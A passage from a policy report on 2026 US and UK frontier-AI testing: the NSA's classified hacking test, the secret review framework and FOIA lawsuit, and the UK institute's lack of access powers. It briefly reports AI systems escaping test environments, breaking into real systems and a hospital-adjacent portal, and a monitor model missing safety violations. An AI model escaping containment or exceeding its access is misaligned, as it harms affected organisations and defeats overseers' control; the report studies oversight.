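The order does not mention the US centre. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden had also asked the NSA to develop classified hacking tests, but he required every agency to send its results to the centre. Under the new order, the NSA's findings lead to an official designation, and nobody has to share them with the centre.

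Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to trusted partners. These are organisations that get a model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release, but public release might come later.

The order also specifies that Section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), officials finished the scheme by its August deadline but have kept it secret.

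#### An imagined model

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron and wants to give it to some banks and power companies on 1 November. In September it asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model, and testers run the classified test. The real threshold is secret, but suppose a model meets it by breaking into a simulated network in at least five of ten attempts. Heron succeeds in seven. The NSA's director consults the other officials and designates Heron a covered frontier model.

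The company can now give the government access to Heron from 2 October, 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners. Agencies test the model further and may also use it to look for flaws in their own systems. Meanwhile, the company and the government agree on who the trusted partners will be. On 1 November those partners receive Heron and start repairing their networks. The order does not specify how long they should have before Heron goes on general sale.

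Suppose that on 31 October the testers think Heron's safeguards are too weak and the company disagrees. The order doesn't let the testers stop the release or give the company a way to appeal against the designation. De Mooy (2026) proposed in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the developer should be free to release the model when the time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons.

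If Heron had succeeded in only four attempts, it would not be a covered model. The scheme would not give the government a 30-day period with it, even if Heron were better than any earlier model at designing a dangerous virus.

#### How voluntary the scheme is

The ban on licensing covers only Section 3 of the order, so it does not limit the government's powers under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and a public version with more safeguards, Fable 5. The suspension also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, the German broadcaster DW reported.

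The department acted after another company warned of a way around the models' safeguards, according to the Brennan Center. Axios reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns with Bessent. The order disrupted the NSA's use of Mythos. In late June the department restored around 100 organisations' access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

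According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, taking part in the scheme might become almost compulsory in practice, because a company that refused could expect scrutiny and reputational damage. The events of June support this view, since a developer that has seen the government take a competitor's product off the market has a strong reason to cooperate.

### Who tests for biology and loss of control

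The order's test measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, wanted the designation to also take account of a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities and its ability to speed up AI research. O'Brien also wanted the NSA to examine models that companies use internally and never plan to release.

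The US centre is still the main known federal tester of AI models for biological risks. Its agreements with developers cover national security risks in general. In July, two people familiar with its work said it was still testing frontier models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre has published little about biology, and it is unclear what became of the classified biological tests that Biden had asked the Energy and Homeland Security departments to help plan.

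No federal agency appears to have a public assignment to test American models for loss of control. The centre has people who could do it, including Paul Christiano, who was still its head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer. But so far the administration has mainly asked the companies to watch for the problem themselves, through a September agreement with six of them.

### Who runs the US centre

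In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, and dropped him within days. Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said the department picked somebody else while Burns was still onboarding. Both accounts could be true, since he could still have been onboarding on his fourth day. Transformer reports that the White House made the decision, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

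His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the centre. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

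The White House had meanwhile gained a share in managing the centre. Around April, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to run it jointly with his department. The news site The Information reported this, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

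Despite joint management, the centre had little influence in June. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle between Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. The centre later tested Anthropic's improved safeguards. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Anthropic quoted the centre's researchers as agreeing that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in repeating that verdict.

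On 29 September Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). By mid-October the centre had its present name, which includes the new term. Trump also appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his "AI czar" to coordinate AI policy across government.

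On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre is still formally part of NIST, so it is unclear who would make the final decision if the White House disliked a test result.

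### The White House Accord

On the same day as the renaming order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US centre, did not sign. The Accord is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

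The Accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Clayton chairs, and agreed on the following deadlines, listed in The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
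- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are meant to monitor the "alignment" of models and make sure they do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord*. Such unexpected access is a form of loss of control, and several companies' models had broken into real systems during tests that summer. The administration had left loss of control out of the centre's mandate in June 2025 and out of the hacking test a year later.

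The companies, rather than the government, will check for it by hiring their own auditors, who have no deadline, according to The Next Web. A company that dislikes an auditor's findings could presumably hire a different one next time. Trump described the Accord as "tremendous self-policing" when it was new, and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

### The case for moving the work

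The NSA's staff know how to break into well-defended networks and how foreign governments do it, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work against real defenders. Most of the British tests have not shown this. The NSA's staff can also build tests from methods too secret to share with a civilian agency. Brianna Rosen of IAPS called the order's classified tests and designation process important steps towards managing the risks systematically.

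The White House's argument for taking over the centre's leadership was that it could give the centre more influence. In June the centre had the test results, but other people made the decision. If its leaders worked closer to the president's advisers, they might have more chance to explain what the results meant. Some supporters also hope that a higher profile will bring the centre money, ABC News reports.

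There is little sign of that money so far. The order depends on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse it must run, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

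In late June, a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the centre a basis in law and raise its yearly funding to $20 million. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State department, partly because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth.

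### The case against

The Brennan Center doubted that the agencies named in the order could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA had escaped deep cuts but lost leaders in what the Brennan Center called a politically motivated purge. The Treasury understands threats to banks but has little expertise in AI. If the Brennan Center is right, the NSA may have even more control over the test than the order suggests, because its two partners are poorly equipped to challenge it.

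Officials with power over the work also disagreed with each other. According to Axios, in June Cairncross thought that the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Bessent and his allies thought that Cairncross lacked urgency. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or bury the centre's findings to please the technology industry. No public example exists of anyone changing a test result, but the Burns affair suggests that political considerations can decide who runs the tests.

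The NSA also has its own uses for the models it assesses. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model for spying might not want the developer to restrict it. The NSA's missions of spying and protecting communications conflicted in a similar way over encryption. The order calls for limits on what the government may do with a covered model during the 30 days, but leaves their definition to the secret scheme.

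#### Separating the standard from the verdict

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake.

The objection slightly overstates the NSA's formal power, since the Treasury and CISA also help write the test. But the order is ambiguous about who sets the threshold. It assigns that job to all three agencies, then adds that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA's director, which could mean either the decision about each model or the threshold itself. Either way, the NSA helps write the test and then applies it.

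The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in cybersecurity and AI. They do not depend on AI developers for money, so they would have no stake in whether a model is designated. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

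This would protect the results from developers better than the Accord does, since the companies hire the Accord's auditors. It would protect them less well from the NSA, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would appoint the assessors and already has contracts with them. An assessor that answered to Congress or NIST would be more independent. The Federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money. Time is the harder problem, because the government has at most 30 days with a covered model.

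The Federation's other proposal is easier to carry out. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Trusted partners get a powerful model before their competitors do, and Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear the government may be quietly choosing who gets a head start. Criteria based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid or a payment network, would let others see whether the selection was fair. Publishing them would not reveal how the NSA tests a model.

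## What each government publishes about its tests

In April 2026, the UK institute published its test of Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Two months later, American officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested, partly because of worries about Mythos.

### The reported order to stop

By 1 May 2026 the US centre had published three reports on Chinese models under its new mandate. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

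On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out President Trump's new AI order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials feared that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. The account rests on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, telling the Journal on the record that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Nobody has published the instruction.

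The reported reason doesn't fit the centre's past reports very well. Those reports covered Chinese models, most of which people could download and test themselves, and the centre had not published a full report on an American model under its new mandate. Officials may have been more worried about what it would publish next. The Journal's sources also described a dispute inside the administration, in which some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

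Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role in testing but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and AI companies. His letter cites the Journal's article, so it is not independent evidence that the instruction existed.

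If there was a pause, it was short or had exceptions. In July the centre published its report on GLM-5.2 and, with the UK institute, its assessment of Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 assessment even included results for American models. The leading American models completed a full exploit in 20 of 41 tasks and the two Chinese models in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

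On 13 August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna quoted the Kimi K3 assessment in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He asked why officials had blocked the centre's reports and why the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The June instruction can't have caused that omission, because the centre had already left the subject out of its May report. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, and Lutnick does not appear to have published any.

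The centre seems to have stopped publishing reports on named models, since none has appeared after July. In November the Associated Press reported more broadly, in an article carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but it still publishes guidance on methods. Under its present name it has released practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

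### The unreleased framework

The White House announced that it had met the 1 August deadline for finishing the voluntary testing framework required by Executive Order 14409. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read it can plan a launch around the review, but a smaller competitor has to guess at the rules.

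In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked six senior officials for the standards the government uses to restrict a model, the legal powers behind them and how a company can appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators asked how much influence the industry had had over the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

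### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices that Cairncross and Kratsios run.

Kratsios's office soon handed over 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four subjects: the text of the framework, the identity of the "trusted partners" who get models early, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

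The two sides had reached an agreement in September, but the US government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, but supplied an index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index.

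| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged discussions |
| Draft of the executive order, 24 May | 7 | Privileged discussions |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

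Officials began clearing trusted partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government withheld the 28 messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that AI companies proposed their own customers. The only record it identified on legal authority was the draft of the order. Officials need little authority to ask companies for voluntary help, so the lack of other records doesn't make the scheme unlawful, but it leaves the senators' question about legal powers unanswered.

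Allen argues that the government now decides which AI products can be released and who may use them. The claim about release goes too far, because the order rules out compulsory licensing. The 28 messages support the claim about who may use the products, at least for access before release.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds. The government can plausibly argue for keeping a hacking threshold secret, but the seven pages very likely also contain something it could safely release, such as how long a review takes or whom a developer can contact about a mistake.

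### What the UK institute publishes and withholds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many of its methods, long-term trends in its results and, since April 2026, hacking scores for named models. It gave both an average result and a success rate for Mythos Preview on its simulated company network, so readers could see that the model usually failed to finish. When AISI compared open-weight models in July, it explained why it had chosen GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and said it intended to test Kimi K3 the same way. Announcing a test in advance makes it harder to drop an awkward result quietly. AISI also reported its own mistakes after its agents attacked real people in July.

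The UK institute's findings on safeguards often reach the public through the developers. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. The US centre may have found less, or it may not have let the companies publish what it found. Both companies had described US findings in 2025.

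The institute withholds the details of its most dangerous biology and chemistry tasks, as well as working attacks on safeguards. It does not appear to have published a rule for deciding what to release, or said who decides. Peter Kyle's remark in Munich that some results could not be public suggests that ministers can set limits. Developers may also be able to limit what is released through the agreements that give the institute access to their models.

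The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the institute because it is part of a government department. Officials can refuse a request on grounds of national security or commercial harm only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. They can refuse without weighing the public interest if the information came from GCHQ or relates to it. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so closer work with the NCSC exempts more of the institute's records from disclosure. Work with Dstl does not have the same effect because Dstl is not on the Act's list of security bodies. There appears to be no published ruling on a request for the institute's test results.

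The American exemption for classified information has no public interest test either. In practice, the US differs because its scheme now centres on a classified test.

| Item | UK institute | US centre | Classified test under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | Mostly public for hacking; dangerous biology and chemistry tasks withheld | Described in its reports; general guidance still appearing | Secret |
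| Model name | Given for most hacking results since April 2026, rarely for biology | Chinese models; American ones only for comparison | No public list of covered models |
| Score | Public for hacking; usually without a model's name for biology and chemistry | Public for Chinese models until July 2026 | Secret |
| Safeguard weakness | Type of attack and effort needed; details go to the developer | Public for Chinese models; some American ones described by developers in 2025 | Nothing published |
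| Government response | Some warnings to businesses; advice to security agencies private | Little published | Messages about trusted partners withheld |

### The case for secrecy

If testers discover that a model's biology filter fails whenever the user writes in a simple cipher, the developer needs to know immediately. But if the public finds out before the developer fixes the filter, anyone can use the cipher to get the blocked answers. Even a score alone can help an attacker. If the UK institute named the model that gives the best advice on failed virology experiments, a beginner who wanted to misuse that advice would know which model to use.

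Publishing test questions can also ruin a test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well by remembering the answers. NIST's new testing platform, AITE, asks organisations to contribute datasets that the public cannot access, according to Defense One (2026). Keeping a threshold secret also protects a test. If a developer knew that a model became "covered" after breaking into five of ten networks, it could adjust the model until it broke into only four. If the NSA built its test from methods that it still uses, publishing the tasks would show foreign governments how to defend against them.

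Companies also have secrets to protect. Competitors can learn what is coming from an unreleased model's scores, and a list of trusted partners is partly a list of customers. Testing is voluntary, so a developer that expects embarrassing publicity could refuse it. The British experience is reassuring so far, since OpenAI was still giving the UK institute early versions of its models in November 2026, seven months after the institute began publishing hacking results by name.

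These arguments for secrecy are strong when applied to test questions, working attacks and the details of weapons tasks. They are weaker for the score of a model already on sale, and they hardly apply to the procedure for reviewing a model.

### The case for publication

Testers make mistakes, and publication helps other people find them. The UK institute overstated the results of its persuasion and fraud studies in its summaries, and readers can tell only because the full papers are public. In August, according to Khanna's letter, a researcher outside government reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. People could investigate the report because they could download the model, which they can't do with a closed model that the NSA has tested in secret.

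Secrecy also lets interested parties choose which results to publish. Nobody outside government can check whether the US centre's June test of Anthropic's model supported suspending foreign access to it. The centre later judged the model's safeguards favourably, and the public learned this from Anthropic.

Customers also have a practical interest in published standards. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The U.S. Senate letter describes 18 days of private negotiation before the government lifted the restrictions completely. Businesses using the models had no published standard that could have warned them. The senators argued that such uncertainty would drive customers to Chinese models, but their evidence was thin. They pointed out that one Chinese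 developer's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension, and that a company under attack had turned to a Chinese model. It did so because American models refused to help with its investigation, which has little to do with secret standards.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data and set national standards. The comparison works well for tests that tell buyers how a product performs, but less well for tests of dangerous abilities, because those results, unlike crash data, could help someone commit a crime.

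Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the Protect Democracy case, told Marcus that secret rules were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". No evidence of corruption in the framework has emerged, but an investigator checking whether officials had favoured a company would look early on at the withheld messages about trusted partners.

### Middle courses

Delaying publication works best for weaknesses that a developer can fix. OpenAI described the flaws that the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent about two months after the test, well after it had fixed them, so the account was of little use to an attacker. Delay doesn't make a method for producing a pathogen any safer to publish. It also doesn't help once people have downloaded a model, so the useful time to publish findings about a downloadable model is just before its release, as the two institutes did with Kimi K3.

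A short summary could cover some of the results that are too dangerous to publish in full. The UK institute could report, for example, that a named model exceeded its developer's biology threshold with its safeguards off but not with them on. This would not disclose any test questions or answers, but attackers would still learn which model was worth the effort of breaking, and readers would have to trust the institute's judgement. The main benefit would be that ministers and the developer could not later claim they had not been warned.

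Reviewers with security clearance could check that judgement. The senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's classified testing, and under what legal authority. Reviewers need the full record from the start. The committee that reviewed the 2006 bioterrorism assessment relied on briefings for its interim report, and later blamed that for the report's mildness. Reviewers also need a secure way to exchange material, which officials failed to set up before the H5N1 dispute.

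Lawmakers are another possible audience. The senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex, so that the public could read the rules and Congress could see the sensitive details. They argued that the executive owes Congress a full account when it uses powers that Congress delegated, such as export controls. But lawmakers can't discuss a classified annex in public, and they get a reply only if officials choose to give one. The one-page American report on undisclosed software flaws shows how little such reporting can contain. A more useful annual report would give the number of models tested, the number that passed each threshold, and the number of reported weaknesses that developers had fixed.

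### Whether a security mandate requires secrecy

The timing is evidence against a simple link between security work and secrecy. The US centre received its security mandate in June 2025 and then published more reports on named models in a year than it had before. The reported order to stop publishing came only after Mythos, when the White House was creating a classified test and giving the NSA the leading role. In Britain, the institute published nothing on a named model's hacking ability for more than a year after its renaming, then began doing so regularly. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, has published warnings and technical reports since 2016.

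A security body can therefore publish a good deal about hacking, but neither institute appears to have published a named American model's score on practical biology questions since 2024. The subject is dangerous enough that a body with "safety" in its name might have been just as cautious.

The two governments also use their test results differently. A British result can lead to a warning or a better safeguard, but it does not by itself change who may use a model. In the US, a classified result can make a model "covered", and officials then help decide who gets it first. Publishing the US results would make those decisions easier to challenge, which gives American officials another reason to keep the results secret.

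## Britain's AI Taskforce and the institute's legal position, autumn 2026

American officials also influence when the UK institute gets new models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. The institute had no legal right to demand access. At the time, Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, was giving the institute a bigger role in his plans for AI.

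### The AI Taskforce and Jade Leung

On 23 September the government announced that Jade Leung would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to Burnham's AI Taskforce. She had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and she left both full-time posts at the end of the month for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Her new roles connect the institute to the taskforce, but she probably has less time for either than she had for her old jobs.

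This taskforce is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which became the institute. The Cabinet Office says it leads "wider work" on AI, but the government does not appear to have published its membership, budget or powers. Two other changes are clearer evidence that AI has gained political weight. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now has a seat in cabinet, and on 30 November Burnham announced that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

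The Cabinet Office also appears to house the institute now. The Cabinet Office published Leung's appointment and the measures Narayan announced in October. The institute's website still listed it under DSIT at the end of November, but this is probably out of date. The government's page for Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) mentions a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which seems to have taken over some of DSIT's work. The institute is therefore still in a civilian department, though the Cabinet Office has long included the secretariat that coordinates national security policy.

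### The October measures

Narayan announced the measures on 12 October at Imperial College London. Few of them had gone beyond plans by early December.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Two pilots finished; ministers are extending the work |
| Test the latest frontier models | Under way, with the developers' consent |
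| Plan the response to incidents involving AI agents | Under way; no plan published |
| Change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI risks, including loss of control | Under consideration; the bill is not yet law |
| Get organisations to report serious AI incidents and near misses | Under consideration |
| Publish a National Cyber Action Plan | Promised for 9 December |
| Support AI verification (ways to check developers' claims about their systems) | Promised, without details |

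The bill is the only legislation involved. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT contractors, and make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the government would amend the bill to deal with loss of control, but the Cabinet Office promised only to "explore" strengthening it. The one amendment that Burnham's office described on 30 November instead concerns a review of whether the rules should cover government services.

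If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the bill would require the hospital to report the attack, but nothing the government has announced would require the agent's developer to submit its next model for testing. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would also need better monitoring, because organisations often discover such break-ins months late. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, took months to come to light.

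On the same day, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its first proposals for how developers should manage risks while they are still building a model. The institute says it does not want to "mandate requirements", but it hopes that good practice could later feed into formal standards. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks, though he had no power to stop them.

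### The directors' letter of 29 November

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. AI systems might eventually do this work without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, people's ability to monitor those systems could weaken. The directors concluded that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but stressed that they were "highly uncertain".

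They knew of no method that makes a model consistently do what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safeguards would work on much more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the figures behind the warning. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued the computing its research agents used in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. That figure does not measure the value of what the agents discovered.

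The institute had also tested how well GPT-6.2 Astra could check records of AI systems' work. According to Faisal, it missed known safety violations in 19% of the records, and in 51% when it could also read the systems' written reasoning. The reasoning may have made bad behaviour look justified. The worse result is worrying because developers often use one model to monitor another.

The passages Burnham read to MPs and those quoted in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (Faisal and The Straits Times, 2026) contain no request for legal powers or money. Burnham doesn't appear to have published a reply to the directors, but he responded the next day before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees, and had the letter published that afternoon.

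He told the committee that humans must stay in control of AI, and proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when a system is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should be a force for good. He suggested the experts might work inside the companies. He hopes to turn the principles into an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

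The letter was probably not the main reason for the announcement. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors signed it, and he told MPs that he had taken considerable advice. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs, doubted the companies would cooperate. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham answered that some people in the industry were asking for intervention.

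*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions £500 million from the Budget for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give the institute's share. On access to models, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but he did not propose requiring them to accept it.

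### Seventeen days without early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change that. Ministers planned in 2024 to put the institute on a statutory footing, but two years later it still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. Nearly all of those companies are American, and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has an American owner.

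The first clear sign of trouble came with Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The company announced in September that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute's investigation of the July incident includes results for Mythos 5.1, so the institute did get the model later.

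On 24 September Politico reported that the White House wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and says a British official confirmed it. Burnham and Trump had met at the United Nations two days earlier.

A senior American official said that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with April, when the institute published its results on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, unless American testers had finished first. American officials could have had another reason for caution, since agents had got out of one of the institute's tests in July, but in Stan's account the official did not mention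 that.

The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American companies could again give the institute early access. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after work with the developers and the US government. The institute had itself paused its riskiest hacking tests until about 1 October, so it is hard to tell how much testing the request prevented.

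Access has continued since then, and UK AISI tested both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. But the White House has shown that it can interrupt British testing with a request, without using any legal power.

The American scheme for early access could cause the same problem. If developers had to wait up to 30 days for the American review, British testers would see a covered model no earlier than the trusted partners did. Their findings could still affect a later public release, but only if the developer left enough time to act on them. The framework is secret, so nobody outside the scheme can tell whether it restricts sharing with allies.

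### Powers, a regulator or goodwill

Parliament could make testing by the institute a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a company that refuses. A legal duty would apply to every developer equally, and none could withdraw over an embarrassing result. Narayan has promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the government has not announced a bill to require testing.

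Such a law would not have solved the problem in September, because Britain can keep a model off its own market but can't make an American company defy American export controls. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably delay its British launch, leaving British organisations to wait for a model that could help them find flaws in their networks.

Compelled access might also be less useful, because a reluctant company could hand over only what the law required and withhold what developers now supply voluntarily, such as model versions without safeguards.

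That is part of a wider worry that companies will tell a regulator less. At present, a developer that tells the institute about a near miss gets expert help. If the same report could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to review it first. The Huawei evaluation centre is some evidence against this worry. Huawei kept giving British evaluators its source code despite several harsh reports, because its sales depended on it. But those evaluators knew what to ask for, while a testing body may not know that a near miss has happened.

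American aviation dealt with this by giving the jobs to separate agencies. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected their confidential reports of mistakes for the aviation regulator. Britain could similarly create an AI regulator with the power to demand models and impose penalties, and leave the institute as a research body. Human rights campaigners also want an independent regulator, mainly to address discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy. Such a regulator could therefore cover harms that the institute no longer studies.

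The separation would work only if companies believed the institute would not pass on what they told it. The regulator would also need its own specialists, who are scarce. Without them it would depend on the institute's judgement, much as NIST depended on the NSA's over Dual_EC_DRBG.

The case for keeping access voluntary is that it has mostly worked. Developers have fixed flaws that the institute found, sometimes before release, and early access returned after 17 days, without a new law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, and want it to rely less on that access. For example, the institute could help set requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body could then certify those firms. They also want the institute to do more research on verification and on tracing what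 AI agents do. They warn against it becoming a research funder, although it already funds research through the Alignment Project.

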